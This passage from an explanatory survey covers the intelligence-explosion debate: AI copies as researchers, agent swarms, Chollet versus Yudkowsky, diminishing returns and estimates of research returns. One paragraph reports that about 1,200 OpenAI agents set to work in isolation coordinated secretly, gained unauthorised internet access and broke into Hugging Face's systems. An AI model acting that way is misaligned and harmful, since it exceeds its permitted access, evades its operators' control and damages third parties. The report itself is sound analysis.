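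Kirk-Giannini replied that the copies would work on many tasks in parallel, so accuracy on one task is the wrong comparison. He imagined a machine that duplicates Ava, a talented engineer at a leading laboratory. The laboratory can make a hundred Avas or hire a hundred more engineers. The duplicates bring no new ideas at first, but they can retrain and think of new ones. The recruits come from a limited pool of talent, so each is likely to be weaker than the one before. He concluded that research effort should grow roughly in proportion to the number of copies.

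The critic accepted this for the first few duplicates, but argued that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots and lack the disagreements that often move science forward. The critic also suspected Kirk-Giannini of picturing AI as a small person inside the computer, when its strengths and weaknesses may be very different from a person's.

The two positions are partly compatible, since the hundredth Ava may be better than the hundredth recruit and still add less than the second Ava did. Kirk-Giannini's comparison supports preferring copies to recruits, but it isn't enough to justify the labour equation, which counts every copy the same. How much the blind spots matter depends on whether the copies stay alike. Their owners can give them different instructions, reading and projects, but they all start from the same training.

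There is some evidence that AI agents tend to converge on the same choice. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,000 agents chose between two meaningless options and began to agree, even though neither option was right and agreeing earned no reward. The agreement was harmless there, but if a thousand agents in a laboratory settled on the same research direction, they would leave other directions unexplored. However, a choice between meaningless options is poor evidence of what agents would do when they had reasons to disagree.

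Tadepalli doubts that any number of copies of a weak AI model can replace a strong one. Standard growth models, Tadepalli objects, add up research labour as if it were all of one kind. This implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and doubts the claim about copies for the same reason. Tadepalli's own model therefore separates efficiency from capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. In this model, an explosion happens only if both improve fast enough.

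Chan and colleagues also doubt that any number of mediocre researchers could replace one genius, but they think this could make an explosion more likely. If one better researcher is worth more than many extra copies, then a gain in capability adds more to the research workforce than the equation accounts for. The point about Radford therefore weakens the case for an explosion at a laboratory that only runs more copies of a mediocre model, but strengthens it at one whose models keep getting better.

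### What large teams of agents have done

People now run AI agents in large teams, often called swarms, so there is some direct evidence of how results change as agents are added. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Naam (2026) argues that this evidence weakens the case for an intelligence explosion. He argues that adding agents mainly helps to solve many problems faster. It does much less to help solve harder problems, and those gains shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. Naam finds that the measured gains are far smaller than those assumed in studies that predict an explosion, but he concedes that there is less experimental data than he would like.

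One of his figures comes from OpenAI, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. This is weaker evidence against copies than it looks, because each experiment needs its own chips. A shortage of chips could explain the gap even if all the agents worked perfectly well together.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, describes Ord's analysis of agent swarms, in which a team of four needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to reach the same performance, or about half as many per agent. Since the four work at the same time, they could in theory finish in half the time. Ord estimates that using ten times as many agents achieves as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. If that rate held at every scale, a thousand agents would achieve as much as one agent with 27 to 125 times as many tokens.

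A thousand copies would then do far less than a thousand times the work of one, at least on a single shared task. Economists find similar losses in human research, where people duplicate each other's efforts. Clark notes that swarms of agents behave much like human teams in this way. Ord had hoped that the losses would be greater among AI agents than among people, since that would make an intelligence explosion less likely, but he was disappointed. Naam and Ord both report diminishing gains from adding agents. They disagree about how large the gains must be for an intelligence explosion, which depends on how hard each further improvement is to find.

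Some of the loss arises because agents can't start a step until the steps before it are finished. Chai (2026), in *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, simulates tasks as networks of such steps. Suppose a project has 100 equally long steps, and the longest chain in which each step depends on the previous one has 20. One agent needs 100 units of time and a team of any size needs at least 20, so a team can be at most five times as fast. A laboratory with many independent projects would lose less, because copies working on separate projects don't have to wait for each other.

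How the copies are organised also matters. *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* (Shaw) describes an experiment at NTT Research in which performance peaked at a certain number of agents and then fell. That might be a lasting limit or a sign that the team was badly organised. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) says he had expected that people would have to design teams of agents as carefully as they build companies, and that working out how would take time. He now thinks he was wrong, because AI turned out to be able to learn how to organise work.

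In 2026, agents at OpenAI organised themselves to carry out a complicated task, though nobody had designed them as a team and their operators didn't want them to work together. Chan and colleagues recount that OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got unauthorised access to the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

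Large teams of agents have also contributed to research. The best-known case is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The economist Noah Smith notes in his introduction to Naam's article that people widely attribute the solution to a large swarm, and Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, puts the swarm at about 10,000 agents. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that swarms cannot help with the hardest problems. But measuring how much the number of agents contributed would require giving a single agent the same total number of tokens and seeing whether it also succeeded.

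### Speed and intelligence

Hutter drew on a distinction similar to Naam's, between solving problems faster and solving harder ones, in his earlier reply to Chalmers. He takes up Chalmers's distinction between a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion, and asks what happens when different parts of a simulated world speed up.

If the minds and their surroundings speed up equally, the inhabitants notice nothing, except that any outside world they can see appears to slow down. If only the minds speed up, they can think longer about each observation and should make better decisions, but they get less new information for each hour of thought. Hutter suspects there is a limit to what anyone can do with a given amount of information. If the extra computing power adds more minds, each mind has no more power than before, so its intelligence stays bounded. The larger society may invent more per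 year, and one could regard it as a single organism that grows more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. Hutter is not convinced that this continues at ever larger sizes. He sees no clear link between how many individuals take part in a decision and how intelligent it is.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises a similar argument from the computer scientist Toby Walsh, that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks. This counts against the idea that speed alone will produce superintelligence. It is a weaker objection to the labour equation, which starts from AI that can already do research as well as a person. Human researchers do find ways to make AI more intelligent, and they would presumably find them sooner if they worked a hundred times faster. A speed explosion among AIs doing research could therefore cause an intelligence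 explosion in the systems they build.

Hutter thought an intelligence explosion implausible with fixed computing power, even if algorithms improved, which would rule out a software intelligence explosion. But he offers little argument for this, and whether he is right depends on how much algorithms can improve. His scenario of fast minds in slow surroundings raises a more serious difficulty, because AI researchers who think a hundred times faster still have to wait for the results of their experiments.

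### Chollet and Yudkowsky on situation

The labour equation assumes that a program keeps its research ability wherever it runs. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, rejected that assumption in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence is always ability at particular problems, in a particular body, environment and culture, so improving the brain alone achieves little, just as speeding up the conveyor belt does not raise a factory's output.

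Chollet gives several reasons. The "no free lunch" theorem shows that no problem-solving method beats random guessing across all possible problems, so he infers that general intelligence does not exist. He adds that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and that children who grow up outside human society do not acquire language. People with exceptionally high IQs do not have exceptional power over their circumstances, and he thinks they would if the brain mattered most. He believes most human problem-solving ability lies in books, computers and institutions. He expects civilisation as a whole to build superhuman AI eventually, but thinks a single AI will be no more able than a single person to build something greater than itself.

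In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) draw a related distinction between "intelligence", an individual's cognitive capacity, and "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example with technology. In their terms, Chollet's objection is that intelligence-explosion arguments attribute techne to the individual.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published that December. He begins with the theorem, which averages over all possible worlds, including worlds of pure noise where nothing can be learned. The real world has patterns, and some methods can learn more of them than others. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a coin that may be biased. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for one particular coin. Laplace's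 rule of succession instead learns from the tosses. After M heads and N tails, the probability it gives to heads on the next toss is

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives a probability of heads of 151/227, or about two thirds. The rule works for a coin with any bias, so it is more general than the fixed guess, though it misses patterns such as strict alternation between heads and tails. A person can spot those patterns, and so is more general still. None of the three is good at every possible problem, but they can still be clearly ranked by generality, so the argument from the theorem fails.

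On bodies and upbringing, Yudkowsky accepts that any mind needs some experience of its situation, but denies that it must need much. He suggests that an AI might learn to control an octopus's body in three days. He also does not think the limits of the cleverest people are informative about AI, because human brains are all close to the same size and design. Chimpanzees also depend on their environment, but humans still became far more capable than chimpanzees.

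Yudkowsky's main example against the argument from civilisation is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days, without studying human games, and surpassed everything people had learned about it. One system can therefore outdo the accumulated work of a civilisation on at least one problem. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can cheaply practise against itself millions of times. Yudkowsky sees no sharp line between Go and general reasoning. AI research falls between the two, because a program can score many experiments automatically but the large ones are expensive to run.

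Another of Yudkowsky's examples raises a problem for the idea of a workforce of copies. In the chess match "Kasparov versus the World", the champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated in an online forum under the guidance of four chess masters. Yudkowsky uses the match to show that one strong mind can defeat many weaker ones, and says the players failed to combine their abilities because human speech is slow. AI agents can exchange messages much faster than people, but some of the same inefficiency may remain if they still communicate mainly in text.

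The disagreement matters most for research. Chollet writes that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asks him to imagine AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster, with access to computers but no new experiments in physics or biology. Yudkowsky guesses that progress might speed up only 50-fold, because the researchers would have to run smaller and quicker experiments. Even if that guess is wrong, it is hard to believe that such researchers would make no difference.

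Chollet's argument is also weaker against present AI systems than against the isolated brain he describes. Companies train these systems on a large part of what civilisation has written and let them use its software, so a new copy starts with much of the situation that Chollet considers essential. But it has to run its experiments on the laboratory's existing chips, which it shares with all the other copies.

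## Diminishing returns and the threshold for an explosion

A million AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would probably find the easy improvements first. Each later improvement would take more work, so the workforce would have to grow to keep the same pace. In a software intelligence explosion, it can grow only through the improvements it finds. Critics argue that this process will peter out, and that defenders of the intelligence explosion have assumed otherwise without justification.

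### Gains that shrink towards a limit

In *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott (2012) objected that a series of increases approaches a limit if each is exponentially smaller than the one before, as with gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on.

Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked the minimum gain, δ, that is part of the argument's definition of every step. This answers the formal point, but defining a minimum gain does not show that it can be achieved, and Chalmers accepts that one can still question whether each system can create the next.

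How quickly the gains shrink also matters. If the first generation gains 10 points, the second 10/2, the third 10/3 and so on, the total has no upper limit, but 100 generations add only about 52 points, and adding 100 points takes more than 12,000 generations. Shrinking gains can therefore add up without limit and still not produce an explosion.

McDermott also argued that every method of improving AI has a limit. Chalmers agrees that a single method is unlikely to lead to superintelligence, but he expects more intelligent systems to think of new methods. A designer who only "climbs hills", making one small improvement after another, can get stuck where no small change helps. Chalmers thinks an intelligent designer can also recognise a promising kind of system that is quite different from the current one, and build that instead.

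He adds that speed and numbers could achieve a great deal even if algorithms were close to their limits. A being that did in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years would be far beyond any human. On fixed chips, however, extra speed and copies have to come from more efficient software. McDermott's objection bears on how hard that efficiency is to find.

### A logarithmic return on intelligence

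In a January 2018 series of blog posts for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Edward Felten proposed a specific way in which returns might diminish. His main example is computer chess. Chess players have Elo ratings, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to win 64% of the time. From the 1980s onwards, the ratings of chess programs rose in almost a straight line, although their computing power and algorithms improved exponentially.

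Felten asks what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess, so that exponential growth in a machine's intelligence brought only linear growth in its performance as a designer. Intelligence I would then improve at a rate proportional to its own logarithm:

rate of change of I = k × log I

After a long time T, intelligence would be roughly proportional to T log T. A machine with a million units of intelligence would improve only twice as fast as one with a thousand, because the logarithm of a million is 6 and that of a thousand is 3. Doubling T from 100 to 200 would multiply intelligence by about 2.3, compared with 2 under linear growth. Machines would keep improving, but their rate of improvement would hardly change.

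Felten finds it "very plausible" that machine design has diminishing returns of this kind, but he does not claim to know that it does, and he regards the question as one for computational complexity theory. He is more confident that Good was not justified in using the word "unquestionably".

Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) reports some readers' objection that a linear gain in Elo is really an exponential gain in quality. The objection has merit, because a program that gains rating points at a steady rate improves its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially. A 100-point lead gives a 64% chance of winning, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and every further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same factor, so a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 and an 800-point lead means 100 to 1. The same record can therefore look linear or exponential, depending on the scale. Felten acknowledges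 in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4* that measuring intelligence in numbers is "fraught with complexity".

Chalmers conceded in 2010 that his argument depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. If it succeeds for one measure, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled version of it, perhaps a logarithmic one. The feedback loop depends on how much an improvement adds to the next round of research, which chess ratings don't measure.

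### Thorstad's doubts about fast growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human-level general intelligence, but questions whether an explosion would follow. Thorstad points out that even if a system's intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to become a thousand times more intelligent. Most defenders of an explosion therefore assume hyperbolic growth, the most common kind of singular growth. Thorstad warns that growth can fit a hyperbola well and then stop. A well-known 1960 model fitted a hyperbola to past world population and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

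Apart from a general demand for strong evidence, Thorstad gives four reasons to doubt that AI will grow so fast. The most important is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish near the surface are caught first and those that remain are deeper and warier. He thinks the history of drugs, crops and computer chips follows this pattern. Replacing human researchers with AI would not help much, he argues, because the difficulty lies in the ideas that remain rather than in who is looking for them. Human research also slows down because researchers have to master a large body of existing knowledge, and he accepts that AI would be better at this.

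Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of the steps in an algorithm become almost instantaneous but the rest cannot be sped up, the whole algorithm runs at most ten times faster. Chips also face physical limits, since the transistors in the best ones are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more densely makes the chips harder to cool. Finally, intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the resources behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, yet few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

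Some of these reasons are weaker than others against a software intelligence explosion. Such an explosion needs no new chips, so the limits on transistors do not affect it directly. The survey of performance has the same problem of scale as Felten's chess ratings. If a laboratory doubles the efficiency of its software, it can run twice as many AI researchers, even if none of them becomes more intelligent. Bottlenecks remain a serious problem, chiefly because research needs experiments. The fishing argument also applies in full, since researchers can run out of easy software improvements just as they can run out of drugs that are easy to discover.

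Thorstad then criticises two defences of fast growth. One is Chalmers's argument for the proportionality thesis, which compares Alan Turing with an average person. Chalmers wrote that a relatively small difference in design ability seems to be the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easiest discoveries, so it cannot show that returns stay high over many generations. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. It is also not obvious that Turing's lead over the average person was small, or that his machines could design anything. These objections are convincing. The example supports the idea that design ability sometimes brings enormous gains, but the thesis requires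 such gains to continue over many generations.

The other defence is in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom divides the problem into two quantities:

rate of change of intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is design effort weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort required to gain one more unit of intelligence. Bostrom gives several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. For example, the makers of the first brain emulation would have many easy improvements left to make, and an AI could absorb a library or move to better hardware. Thorstad finds these reasons plausible but sees no reason to think the gains would be large and lasting enough for an explosion. Bostrom also suggests that a single insight might produce superintelligence, but Thorstad thinks this restates the hope without giving evidence for it.

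Bostrom derives his most explosive result by assuming, based on the history of computing, that a system's capability I has doubled every 18 months under constant effort. Its rate of change is then proportional to I, so recalcitrance must be proportional to 1/I. If the AI then takes over the work and supplies effort in proportion to I, the rate of change, which is effort divided by recalcitrance, becomes proportional to I². In Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months.

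Thorstad replies that hardware capacity is not intelligence, and that the research effort behind its growth was far from constant. Each doubling of hardware capacity came to need about 18 times as much research as before. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, in which case Bostrom's model would not give even exponential growth. This conclusion is too strong for the chips themselves, because Bostrom defines recalcitrance per unit, not per doubling. Each doubling adds twice as many transistors as the last, so after some twenty doublings, the effort per added transistor has fallen enormously despite the 18-fold rise in effort per doubling. Thorstad's conclusion would hold for intelligence if every doubling of hardware added the same fixed amount of it, but that again depends on the choice of scale. He does establish that Bostrom ignored a real increase in difficulty, though whether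 it is large enough to prevent an explosion is a quantitative question.

### Jones's equation

More recent defenders of the intelligence explosion include diminishing returns in their models. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask which of two opposing forces is stronger. Better AI speeds up progress by doing more research, but progress slows as further improvements become harder to find.

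Several of these models use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research produces technology. Ord writes it in this form:

rate of progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology. In a model of AI research, it is usually the efficiency of AI software.
- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher. It has nothing to do with Chalmers's δ.
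- λ (lambda) describes the "stepping-on-toes effect", in which researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. It is at most 1. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.6 times as fast, since 2^0.7 is 1.62.
- β (beta) describes the "fishing-out effect", which is Thorstad's pond. It is above 0, and the larger it is, the faster ideas get harder to find.

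The role of β is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives progress as a growth rate:

growth rate = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

Every doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve if β is 1, and cuts it by about 29% if β is 0.5. In a laboratory with a fixed human staff, the growth rate would therefore fall year after year. Technology had nevertheless grown exponentially, and Jones attributed this to population growth, which supplied more and more researchers.

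AI could supply them much faster. Once AI does all the research, labour equals chips times efficiency, or L = C × A, where C is the stock of chips. Putting this into the equation gives

growth rate = δ × (C × A)^λ ÷ A^β = (δ × C^λ) × A^(λ−β)

In a software intelligence explosion the chips are fixed, so the part in brackets is constant. Doubling A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there are twice as many AI researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because the next improvements are harder to find. If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up with every doubling, so the acceleration is self-sustaining. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, growth slows down.

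Researchers usually state this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, which has to be above 1. The ratio is useful because it can be measured. If a field keeps efficiency growing at a steady rate by hiring more and more researchers, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so efficiency doubles λ/β times for every doubling of the workforce. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, count cumulative research work instead, so 200 people working for a year count as twice as much as 100. When a workforce grows exponentially, its cumulative work doubles as often as its size.

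*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* illustrates the returns to research, r, with a doubling of the number of researchers. If this doubles software efficiency, r is 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, r is 2. When r is above the threshold of 1, doubling research effort produces AI that can do more than twice as much research. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls the outcomes above and below the threshold "foom" and "fizzle", terms it borrows from the researcher Ajeya Cotra.

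From here on, r means the ratio λ/β. Ord instead uses r for the exponent of A in the equation for the rate of progress, which is 1 + λ − β. Both quantities are above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, so either one can be used to tell whether progress accelerates. But their values usually differ. For example, with λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, the ratio is 1.4 and Ord's exponent is 1.2.

### Two cases with diminishing returns

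Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Two examples show how much this factor matters. Both use values chosen only for illustration, including a λ of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes 12 months.

In the slowing case, β is 1, so r is 0.7 and each doubling takes 2^0.3, or 1.23, times as long as the last. In the accelerating case, β is 0.5, so r is 1.4 and each doubling takes 2^(−0.2), or 0.87, times as long as the last.

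| Doubling | Efficiency afterwards (start = 1) | Slowing case: months for this doubling | Slowing case: total months | Accelerating case: months for this doubling | Accelerating case: total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 4 | 14.8 | 26.8 | 10.4 | 22.4 |
| 3rd | 8 | 18.2 | 45.0 | 9.1 | 31.5 |
| 4th | 16 | 22.4 | 67.4 | 7.9 | 39.5 |
| 5th | 32 | 27.6 | 94.9 | 6.9 | 46.4 |
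| 10th | 1,024 | 78.0 | 363 | 3.4 | 69.5 |
| 20th | about 1 million | 624 | 3,271 | 0.9 | 86.9 |

In the accelerating case, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the previous one. The waiting times shrink here, rather than the gains as in McDermott's series, and they add up to 12 ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 93 months when calculated without rounding. The model therefore fits infinitely many doublings into less than eight years. Real software cannot do this, but the curve could still describe the first ten or fifteen doublings well.

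The cases are hard to tell apart for the first two years. After two doublings, the accelerating case is only about four months ahead. It reaches a thousandfold improvement in less than six years. The slowing case takes 30 years to reach the same point and more than 270 years to reach a millionfold improvement.

The slowing case is still much faster than research without the feedback loop. If the same laboratory kept a fixed human staff, β at 1 would mean linear growth, so if the first doubling took a year, a 1,024-fold improvement would take 1,023 years. "Fizzle" is a misleading word for the slowing case, because AI that falls short of the threshold could still transform research over a few decades.

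### What moves a laboratory across the threshold

Neither δ nor the number of chips appears in r. A laboratory that started with twice the growth rate would go through both columns of the table in half the time, but the slowing case would still slow down. Burtsev makes the same point with a more general model. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number for improvements, much like the one that epidemiologists use for infections:

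reproduction number = χ × a ÷ σ

Here a is the extent to which better AI raises the productivity of later research, χ (chi) is the share of that benefit that remains in the next system after testing, review and deployment, and σ (sigma) is the rate at which research gets harder. If capability is measured by the logarithm of efficiency, χ × a corresponds to λ and σ to β. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds if the ratio (χ × a)/σ is above 1, and its effect dies away if the ratio is below 1.

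Burtsev concludes that the speed of progress alone can't show whether a system has crossed the threshold. More money, chips or staff can produce fast progress below it, and a system that has just crossed it may speed up too gradually for anyone to notice. The crossing also doesn't have to happen at a particular level of intelligence. Better testing could push a system over the threshold with no change in the AI, by letting more of its useful ideas reach the next system.

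Laboratories also learn from each other. Suppose each unit of improvement at one laboratory leads to 0.6 units at that laboratory in the next round, and to another 0.6 units at a rival that copies the idea. If the same holds for the rival, each laboratory is below the threshold by itself, but together they turn every unit of improvement into 1.2. Burtsev shows that an industry can amplify its own progress this way even though no single company could.

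The need for experiments makes the threshold harder to reach. Davidson and Houlden treat research as a combination of thinking and computing power for experiments, where α (alpha), a number between 0 and 1, is the weight given to thinking. Adding AI researchers then contributes less, and the ratio becomes r = λα/β. If α is 0.5, the accelerating case has an r of 0.7 and no longer accelerates, and its doublings take 12, 13.3 and 14.8 months. Whether progress accelerates therefore depends heavily on how much AI researchers can achieve without more experiments.

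Returns can also worsen as software improves. In Jones's equation, efficiency grows without limit even in the slowing case, but real software must have some maximum efficiency. Davidson and Houlden add a ceiling by subtracting a constant from r after each doubling, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. If the ceiling in the accelerating case is 20 doublings above the starting point, r starts at 1.4 and drops by 0.07 each time. Doubling times then shrink from 12 months to about 7 at the seventh doubling before lengthening again, and the thousandfold improvement takes about 86 months instead of 70. Efficiency stays finite, but the acceleration lasts long enough to matter. Davidson and Houlden admit that their rule for the decline is very specific and could be too aggressive or too conservative.

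### Does the argument assume that returns don't diminish?

The criticism is fair for some versions of the argument. Good did not discuss returns. Chalmers called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but his proportionality thesis requires that they not set in until superintelligence is near. Bostrom's assumption that recalcitrance falls as 1/I amounts to setting β to zero, which means that each proportional improvement on what researchers already have is no harder to find than the last.

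This criticism is unfair to models based on Jones's equation. Returns diminish in two ways in both worked cases. Doubling the number of researchers does not double the rate of progress, because λ is below 1, and the same research effort yields less proportional growth as efficiency rises, because β is above 0. One case still accelerates. An explosion can happen despite diminishing returns, but it needs the workforce to grow fast enough to outpace the increase in difficulty. Thorstad himself notes that many arguments for the singularity include declining research productivity.

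He argues, however, that even a small decline becomes very large over many cycles of self-improvement. This is true of the difficulty alone, but the workforce grows over the same cycles, and if λ stays above β, it outgrows the difficulty at every doubling. The fishing argument shows that β is above zero, but ruling out an explosion would require showing that β is above λ.

Felten's model does meet this stricter requirement. A logarithm eventually grows more slowly than any positive power, so his assumption is like setting λ close to zero and β to 1, which puts r far below the threshold. But he based that assumption on a comparison between machine design and chess. If a laboratory can double its research staff by doubling the efficiency of its software, λ is close to zero only if the extra researchers contribute almost nothing.

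The threshold also means that the proportionality thesis needs a time limit. In the slowing case, each system still leads to one that is twice as efficient, so a thesis with no time limit would hold. Chalmers's argument would fail there only because each step takes longer than the last, until the next system no longer arrives "soon after". In either case, McDermott's limit appears only if the model has a ceiling.

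A sceptic can still argue that β is already larger than λ, or that it will become larger after a few doublings, as the easy improvements run out. In the example with a ceiling, r falls below 1 after six doublings, when efficiency has risen 64-fold. If the ceiling were five doublings above the starting point, r would fall below 1 after two doublings, and the explosion would end before efficiency had risen much more than fourfold.

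## Measurements of the returns to AI research

Researchers can test a sceptic's claim that β is larger than λ, or soon will be, by comparing how fast a technology improves with how fast the research effort behind it grows. Economists made this comparison for other technologies before anyone made it for AI.

### Falling research productivity

The best-known study is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues. They measured research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it, and found that this productivity had fallen steeply. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, by Chan and colleagues, cites the study as evidence that computer hardware, farming and drug development kept up their rates of progress only by using much more research labour.

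A field can have falling research productivity and still be above the threshold. The research effort behind each doubling of chip capacity rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times. Dividing twenty by four gives an r of about 5. An r above 1 produces acceleration only if the technology itself does the research. Chip progress did not become explosive because people did the research, and better chips did not add to the number of people. The figure of 5 is also too high for a comparison with AI labour, since Bloom and colleagues measured research by spending, which pays for equipment as well as people.

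### Estimates of r for software

The calculation for AI software is a single division:

r = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research input

This ratio equals λ/β if both have grown at steady rates. Tadepalli, for example, estimates that AI efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading laboratories about 2.4-fold. In the continuous growth rates that economists use, these are 0.92 and 0.86, so r is 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07.

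Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho studied chess programs in 2024. A year later, Ho and Parker Whitfill published estimates for several areas of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues (2024) | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
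| Tadepalli (2026) | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson (2025) | Several areas of machine learning and computer science | none | 1 to 4 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. Language models, the most relevant field, have the highest central value, but theirs is also the result that a growing supply of chips is most likely to have distorted.

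Both numbers in the division are uncertain. Ho and Whitfill measured research input by counting the people who published papers in a field. Chan and colleagues point out that a narrow count leaves out neighbouring fields that contributed ideas, while a broad one includes people who contributed nothing. Tadepalli's figure of 0.86 is based on staff at leading laboratories, but research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year. If laboratories mostly build on each other's ideas, the slower rate may be the right one, which would make r about 4.4. Counting the computing power used for experiments as a research input raises the growth rate to 1.15 and lowers r to 0.8. The choice of what to count as research can therefore move the estimate across the threshold.

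Efficiency is just as hard to measure. Some improvements help only when laboratories train larger models, so estimates based on years of rapid growth in computing power may attribute gains to software that depended on more chips. That would make the estimates of r too high for a software intelligence explosion, in which the number of chips stays fixed. But most estimates cover only a model's initial training, and including later training and better tools would raise them.

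Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's results to estimate how fast an explosion would be. Averaging the central estimates across three areas of AI gives them a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Starting from a doubling of efficiency every 4.5 months, they find that progress would become ten times faster in about a year and a half. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, the opposite of the "stepping on toes" effect, in which duplicated work makes it less than twice as fast. The speed of an explosion depends on λ minus β, so the value of λ matters even if the ratio of the two, r, is right. With a λ of 0.7 and a β of 0.5, r is still 1.4, but the same tenfold acceleration would take more than two and a half years.

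### Capability and efficiency as separate conditions

All these estimates treat AI progress as one quantity, whereas Tadepalli's model sets separate conditions for efficiency and capability. In this model, AI research consists of many tasks, some of which only people can do. If AI becomes more efficient but no more capable, the automated tasks take almost no compute, but people still have to finish the rest. If AI becomes more capable but no more efficient, the same computing power is spread over more tasks, and the AI workforce does not grow.

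The efficiency condition is that the r of the previous table, applied to the cost of running AI, is above 1. The capability condition is that

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth rate of research input)

is also above 1. Here σ (sigma) measures how well extra work on one task makes up for a lack of work on another. At zero, it doesn't help at all, and the scarcest task sets the pace. Nobody has measured σ for AI research, so Tadepalli borrows a value of 0.61 from a model of how AI automates the economy. With that value, halving the share of tasks that need people raises the most that a fixed human staff could achieve with unlimited AI help almost sixfold.

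The human-only share is not public either, so Tadepalli infers how fast it shrinks from tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes skilled people, then finds the length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software and the rest to more computing power for training, then estimates how much research work lies in longer tasks. In the baseline, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people, and the capability returns come to 3.45, well above the threshold.

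The 60% figure depends on only 15 tasks, those that took people more than four hours. If Tadepalli fits the same curve to all tasks longer than an hour, each doubling automates about 30% of the remaining work, and the capability returns fall to about 1.4. That still meets the condition, but by a much smaller margin. The method also assumes that a task's length determines how hard it is for AI. A short decision about which project to pursue might be harder to automate than a week of programming.

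Efficiency returns are much closer to the threshold, at 1.07. The growth rate behind them is an average of four estimates that disagree widely:

| What the estimate measures | Growth a year | Weight in the average | r from this estimate alone |
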